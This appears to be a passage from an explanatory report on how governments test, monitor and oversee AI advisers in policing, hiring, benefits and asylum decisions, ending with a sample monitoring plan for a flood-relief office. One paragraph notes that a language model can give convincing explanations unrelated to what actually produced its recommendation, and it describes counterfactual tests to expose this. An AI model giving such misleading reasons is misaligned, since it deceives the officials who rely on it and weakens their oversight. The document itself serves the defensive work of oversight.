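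Mahmood announced that the government would restore the Home Secretary's power to dismiss chief constables, which Parliament had removed in 2011. In January, only the local police and crime commissioner could dismiss Guildford, though the opposition disputed this. The restored power would make it easier to punish a failure like this one, but would do little to help anyone notice it in time. Mahmood also said that police should use AI, and promised to say more about its accuracy in a White Paper on police reform.

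The inspectorate dealt more directly with the error in its final report, in September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate told chief constables to put robust quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment made with AI. It also recommended that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI. The UK Resilience Academy is supposed to publish new guidance for safety groups by the end of 2026, saying that members should declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output.

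Other forces have had trouble with informal use of AI. In June, the head of the police chiefs' national AI centre said several forces had been told to stop using it to draft court statements, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that a senior Derbyshire officer was under investigation over decisions in criminal cases.

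Nobody knows how many other police reports contain false claims like the one about the West Ham match, because informal AI use leaves no central record. A force could estimate how common they are in its recent risk assessments by picking 200 factual claims at random and having someone outside the original team trace each to its source. The audit would cover human errors as well as AI ones and wouldn't depend on staff admitting which tools they had used.

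## What government rules require before and after deployment

An audit of that kind finds false claims only after officials have relied on them. Several governments try to catch bad AI advisers sooner by requiring agencies to test them before use and monitor them afterwards. The rules of the United States, Canada, the European Union and Britain all call for some testing and some human oversight, but none requires an agency to prove that its AI is at least as good as the people it assists.

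### Four sets of rules

The American rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that AI used for bail decisions, asylum screening or detecting benefit fraud is high-impact. It does not cover national security systems.

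The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that help an official make an administrative decision as well as those that replace the official. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into production. The assessment places the system on one of four levels, and the requirements get stricter with each level. Because it is hard to decide which systems the directive covers, the secretariat published a separate manual, *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

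The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, lists high-risk uses that include deciding who gets welfare benefits, assessing asylum claims and assisting judges. The duties for these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act set a deadline of August 2030 for older systems that public authorities already used.

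Britain relies mainly on guidance. The government's AI Playbook of 2025 sets out principles for officials, and the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard tells departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. In late September 2026, new guidance told civil servants to use AI only when necessary, choose smaller models and keep their prompts short. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had the guidance rewritten within days because he wanted officials to use AI more. The change did not remove a safety rule, since the first version had aimed to save energy and money. The new version tells staff to check AI output for inaccuracy and bias, and to use the systems their departments provide.

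| | US memorandum | Canadian Directive | EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | British guidance and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them | A list that includes benefits, policing, asylum and courts | All AI use by officials; public records for the more influential tools |
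| Must AI match people or another option? | No, but the agency compares the expected benefit with its existing process | No, but the department reports how well the system meets the programme's goals | No, but the developer states how accurate the system is | No, but the record describes the old process and the alternatives considered |
| Testing | Before use, with a review by someone who did not build the system | Before use, for bias and other unintended results; expert review at higher levels | By the developer, against measures and thresholds set in advance | Guidance recommends it, and the record describes it |
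| Monitoring | Ongoing, with periodic human review | Scheduled checks of outcomes | By developer and agency, with logs kept for at least six months | Guidance recommends it |
| Human oversight | "Suitable" for the use, by trained staff | A person makes the final decision at the two highest levels | Trained people with authority to overrule or stop the system | Officials check the output and remain responsible |
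| Appeal | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | The department explains how to challenge the decision | A right to an explanation and to complain to a regulator | Existing appeals, plus human review of fully automated decisions |
| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer can waive safeguards but must report this to OMB | No general waiver; the highest-impact systems need the Treasury Board's approval | Regulators can allow early use for urgent reasons such as public security | Departments can withhold records for reasons such as security |
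| Withdrawal | Stop if the system does not comply or nobody can control its risks | No fixed trigger, but higher levels need backup plans | Suspend use if the system poses a risk | No fixed trigger |

American rules used to come closer to requiring that AI be better than the alternative. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which M-25-21 replaced, barred an agency from using an AI system unless its benefits "meaningfully" outweighed its risks. If the agency couldn't measure the benefit, it had to show that AI suited the task better than other strategies did. It also had to repeat its real-world tests at least once a year. Under M-25-21, an agency must describe the expected benefit compared with "existing agency processes," but it doesn't have to show that the AI is better, and it sets its own schedule for reassessment.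 If the agency has just cut its staff, its existing process may also be easy to improve on.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, proposes a stricter procedure. An agency would collect evidence that the system works for the particular use and has strengths that other solutions lack. It would also adopt "no-go criteria", findings that rule the system out. Amsterdam's team had one such criterion, bias, but never said how much would be too much.

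The American rules are also lenient on pilots. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out where possible. Smart Check's pilot in Amsterdam was limited in scale and duration, but the people it flagged still faced real investigations. A safer exemption would cover only pilots in which nobody acts on the AI's output.

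### When advice is the "principal basis" of a decision

Most of the American safeguards apply only when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Otherwise, the agency can skip the testing, the impact assessment and the monitoring. An adviser leaves the decision to someone else, so an agency can often argue that its AI adviser is exempt.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) explains how the government's personnel office, OPM, applies the test. If an official independently reviews the evidence behind an AI recommendation before adopting it, OPM thinks the official's own judgement justifies the decision. The AI is then generally not a principal basis for the decision, even if it screened the applicants' résumés and recommended rejecting some. But if officials in practice approve the AI's output without examining the underlying documents,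 or merely restate its reasons, the agency must treat the system as high-impact. Kupor also asks agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening by sampling, with particular attention to people the process would eliminate.

This distinction is sensible but hard to apply honestly, because the exemption removes the testing and monitoring that would show whether officials really form their own view. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote in a blog post that OPM wanted the memo to help "overly cautious" agencies, which had treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can summarise candidates and recommend whom to hire, obviously affect the outcome, and still escape the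 safeguards.

An agency could settle the question with a small experiment, giving some officials applications with the AI's recommendations and others the same applications without them. If the first group rejected 30% of applicants and the second 20%, the AI would have changed at least ten decisions in every 100, whatever the officials wrote in the file. The experiment would also show whether the tool saves any time once officials read everything Kupor expects them to read.

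The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, provided they don't materially influence the result. The developer first judges whether a system qualifies. The developer of a tool like the Home Office's interview summaries could plausibly claim the exemption, although a summary that omits an arrest may decide the case. Canada's Directive largely avoids this problem because it covers systems that assist an official.

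### What agencies had done by late 2026

American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Their 2025 inventories listed 445 high-impact uses, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Among the uses Brookings could match from 2024 to 2025, agencies had moved 32 out of the strictest category, including FBI tools for sorting threats. They moved more than half of these because the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

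Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies in April what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also moved four others out of deployment. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring and independent review as unfinished. The Energy Department reclassified two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, so the safeguards no longer applied. The departments of Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security had not published updates. FedScoop described only one waiver, at the Energy Department, for a tool the department didn't class as high-impact anyway. Reclassifying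 a system goes further than a waiver, and the agency doesn't have to justify it again every year, as it would a waiver.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But the department had also moved a licence plate tracking tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted the entries about its safeguards. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for about a year before the department disclosed it in the inventory. The department also retired "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate people in immigration proceedings from 1 to 5 on the risk that they would abscond. It gave no public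 explanation, so other agencies can't learn whether the score predicted badly, was biased or had become unnecessary.

The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, found in September that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inventory omitted a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all six resulting recommendations.

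These reports measure whether agencies completed their paperwork. An agency that filled in the testing field may have run a careful trial or just a quick demonstration, and one that left it blank may still have tested its system well. Publishing the test results, with the number of cases and the error rates, would let outsiders judge how well a system was tested. Some reclassifications are surely right, since an office assistant that drafts emails doesn't need the same scrutiny as a bail score.

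British departments were also slow to comply. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, complained in March 2025 that they had published only 33 transparency records by January.

### Whether people can do the checking

All four sets of rules rely on a person to notice when the AI is wrong. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that do this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't do this checking. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations or training don't reliably fix this. A rule that depends on their vigilance therefore protects less than intended. It may even do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and then blame that official when something goes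 wrong.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its elected representatives would then review this justification. If people turned out to be unable to catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could not count their presence as a safeguard.

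The experiments with planted errors support the first part of his argument, since even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Rare errors are probably even harder to catch. An official who reads 20 recommendations a day from an AI that errs once in 100 cases will see about one mistake a week, among 99 correct recommendations. But a lower catch rate doesn't always mean more harm. If an AI errs in 10% of cases and officials catch 80% of the errors, two mistakes get through in every 100 cases. If a better AI errs in 2% of cases and officials grow careless and catch only 30% of the errors, 1.4 get through.

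Defenders of human oversight can reply that some forms of it work. A second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer corrected many mistakes that people advised by the AI had let stand, and the West Point cadets relied on advice more sensibly than the public did. These results give more reason to adopt Green's test than to reject it, since the test would favour the designs that work. Defenders can also reply that a person does more than catch errors. An applicant can explain unusual circumstances to a caseworker, and may reasonably want someone to have considered them. That is a good reason to keep a caseworker, but an agency that keeps one for this reason shouldn't record it as a control on accuracy.

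The more serious objection is that Green asks for proof only when an agency adopts an algorithm. Amsterdam, for example, didn't have to justify returning to its own biased caseworkers. Putting the whole burden of proof on the new system protects weak existing processes. Green's requirement would be fairer if the agency also had to test its existing process the same way.

The staff time needed for testing matters too. If reviewing an asylum interview with an AI summary takes 49 minutes, as in the Home Office's pilot, a test with 200 planted faults would need about 163 hours. A national asylum system can easily spare that time, but it would be excessive for a council tool that handles 300 minor requests a year. An elected body also couldn't examine thousands of systems. It would be reasonable to require the evidence for high-impact uses and spot checks for the rest.

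None of the four sets of rules requires such evidence now. OMB's 2024 memorandum told agencies to train staff to combat automation bias, and the EU AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it, but people can know about a bias and still be unable to resist it. Agencies may also decide the matter on staffing grounds before they have the evidence. The Agriculture Department official whom Will quotes said his agency could no longer afford a person in the loop. If an agency can't staff a safeguard, it should say so in its impact assessment and judge the system as if the safeguard didn't exist.

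### Limits, reasons and responsibility

Officials who can't check every piece of advice can still control what they ask an AI to do and what it has to show them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for a model in American administrative law. Congress hands decisions to agencies that know more than it does and may develop their own goals, and courts supervise those agencies without being able to redo their science. Caputo mainly discusses using AI to govern AI, for example to decide how risky a system must be before it needs a full safety evaluation, but his comparison is also useful for other AI advisers.

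Caputo draws lessons from the law, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to say so clearly if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance. By analogy, the flood relief office might ask its AI to estimate whether a flood caused the damage in a claim, citing the documents it relied on. The office would not ask the AI to decide who deserves help, or how many wrong payments are worth accepting to avoid one wrong refusal. Caputo suggests that people might keep the most consequential choices for themselves, and that an accountable person might still need to accept or reject an AI's proposal on technical matters.

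The law also requires agencies to consider the whole record and give the true reasons for a decision, not a justification invented afterwards. Judges reviewing federal regulations, for example, can then check how an agency reached its conclusion even when they can't judge the conclusion itself. Public participation adds another check, because the people affected often know things the agency doesn't. In the relief office, a claimant who could read the AI's reasons might point out that it had confused two addresses.

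The analogy is weakest when it comes to giving reasons. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its recommendation, and nobody can question it under oath. Caputo hopes that research on reading a model's internal workings, or monitoring its written reasoning, will eventually give more insight into an AI's motives than courts have into an agency's. Meanwhile, an office can test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If the AI recommends refusing a claim because the repair invoice is older than the flood, staff can change the date on a copy and run the claim again. If the AI still recommends refusal but gives a different explanation, the date was probably not the real reason. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and American courts are revising much of the law he draws on.

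Responsibility for AI advice falls on people at several levels. The new British guidance tells officials that they are responsible for "any content or decisions" they make using AI. That is fair if an official pastes an unchecked claim into a briefing, as happened in Birmingham, but less so if someone more senior chose a faulty tool or left too little time for checking. M-25-21 deals with this by requiring a named person to sign an acceptance of the risk for each high-impact use, after seeing the independent reviewer's comments. It says this person should be at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results. A signatory too junior to stop the project would take the blame for failures without having the power to prevent them.

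The people above the signatory answer to the public. In Britain, ministers answer to Parliament for their departments' decisions, including those officials make in their name, and the most senior official in each department answers to MPs for how it spends its money. AI advice doesn't change either duty. A minister should be able to tell Parliament why the department uses an AI, who can turn it off and how often it is wrong, which the department can know only if someone has been measuring its errors. The minister can't be expected to know why it misread one claim.

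### A monitoring plan for one adviser

Suppose the flood relief office has finished a trial of its AI adviser and now receives 2,000 claims a month. In the trial, caseworkers decided 85% of claims correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's recommendations. A claim took them 40 minutes without the AI and 25 minutes with it. The following plan would show whether that benefit lasts. All the figures are invented except the accuracy of the caseworkers and the AI in the earlier flood example.

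**Logs.** For each claim, the office stores the model's version, its instructions, the documents it received, its recommendation and its reasons. It also stores the caseworker's decision, the time taken and the reason for any override. It keeps all this until the period for appeals and audits ends. An American agency could not rely on records law to ensure this. In August, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026), the National Archives issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes one depends on factors such as whether the agency relies on it to make decisions, and agencies may destroy some of these records as soon as they no longer need them. The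 Transportation Department's seven-day limit would be far too short here, because most claimants wouldn't yet have appealed.

**Claims without AI.** Each month the office picks 200 claims at random, and caseworkers decide them without the AI. The office gives up 50 hours a month that the AI would have saved, but the staff stay in practice and the office gets a current baseline. Otherwise it would have to compare the AI's performance with caseworkers' performance from the year before, as Amsterdam had to.

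**Random rechecks.** Experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision. Another specialist settles any disagreement. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, the office needs a sample of

*n* = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

It rounds this up to 400 AI-assisted claims every quarter and adds 100 of the claims decided without AI. The 400 rechecks should find about 40 wrong decisions if the error rate is still 10%, and about 60 if it has risen to 15%, at which point the AI no longer helps. Under its stopping rule, the office suspends the AI in any quarter when these rechecks find 52 or more wrong decisions. At a 10% error rate, this would happen by chance in about 3% of quarters, while at 15% the rule would catch the problem within a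 single quarter 88% of the time.

After a year, the office will have rechecked 1,600 claims decided with the AI and 400 decided without it, enough to measure the difference between the two error rates to within about four percentage points. Estimates for small groups will be less precise. A group that makes up a tenth of claimants would account for about 160 of the AI-assisted rechecks, and its error rate would have a margin of error of nearly five points. An office worried about a particular group should therefore recheck more of that group's claims.

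**Planted errors.** Each quarter, the office also adds 50 closed claims with deliberately wrong recommendations to the caseworkers' queue, and removes them before any money is paid out. It tells staff about the practice, but not which claims are planted. The number of errors caseworkers catch shows whether they are still checking the recommendations. The overall error rate can hide a lapse in checking while the AI is performing well.

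Monitoring takes about 354 hours of staff time a quarter, mostly for the rechecks. The AI saves 15 minutes on each of 5,400 claims, or 1,350 hours, so monitoring uses about a quarter of the time saved. If the office can't spare that much, it can sample fewer claims, but it will take longer to notice a problem.

Caseworkers, claimants and appeal panels can report a suspected error. If bad advice may have left a family without housing, the system's owner reviews the case within one working day and searches the logs for similar claims. The office should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that the advice is accurate. At an error rate of 10%, about 540 AI-assisted claims a quarter would be decided wrongly, so a dozen reports would cover about 2% of the errors.

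**Retesting after updates.** The office keeps 400 closed claims with agreed answers and does not give those answers to the supplier. Before accepting a new version of the model, it runs both versions on all 400. Suppose the new version corrects 24 of the old one's mistakes but makes 40 new ones. It gets 16 more claims wrong, a difference of four percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 7.9 points. The office should keep the old version and ask the supplier what changed. If a new version passes, the office runs it in parallel for a month, because old claims may not resemble new ones. The office also replaces some of the test claims every year, and it repeats the test when its claim forms change, since new input can make an unchanged model worse.

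The head of claims is the system's named owner, who is responsible for it and accepts its risks in writing. The owner and a deputy can each suspend the AI without asking the supplier or the technology department. The owner also controls the budget for the checks and publishes the results every quarter, including the number of wrong refusals. The minister answers for the decision to use the system and for giving the owner enough staff to run the plan.

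**Continuity.** The supplier may retire the model, raise its price or go out of business. Many agencies face this risk, since Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed federal uses whose developers are known. At the conference Will reported on, a Library of Congress official said that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment". This makes it easier for an agency to switch to a better tool, but the agency may have nothing left if the service stops.

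The relief office needs about 1,000 hours of staff time a month to decide its claims and run its checks. If the AI disappeared, staff could decide 1,500 claims a month in those hours, and the backlog would grow by 500 a month. If the office had skipped the checks, used AI on every claim and cut its staff to match, it would have only 833 hours. After losing the AI, it could decide 1,250 claims a month, and the backlog would grow by 750 a month. Finding and testing a replacement might take six months, which would mean a backlog of 3,000 claims in the first case and 4,500 in the second.

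The contract should therefore require at least six months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model, and let the office keep its logs and data in a form that other systems can read. M-25-21 similarly advises agencies to consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. A contract can't help much if the supplier goes bankrupt, so the office also tests a second company's model on its 400 closed claims every quarter and keeps a list of former caseworkers it could call back. Once a year, it turns the AI off for a week without warning the staff and counts how many claims they decide.
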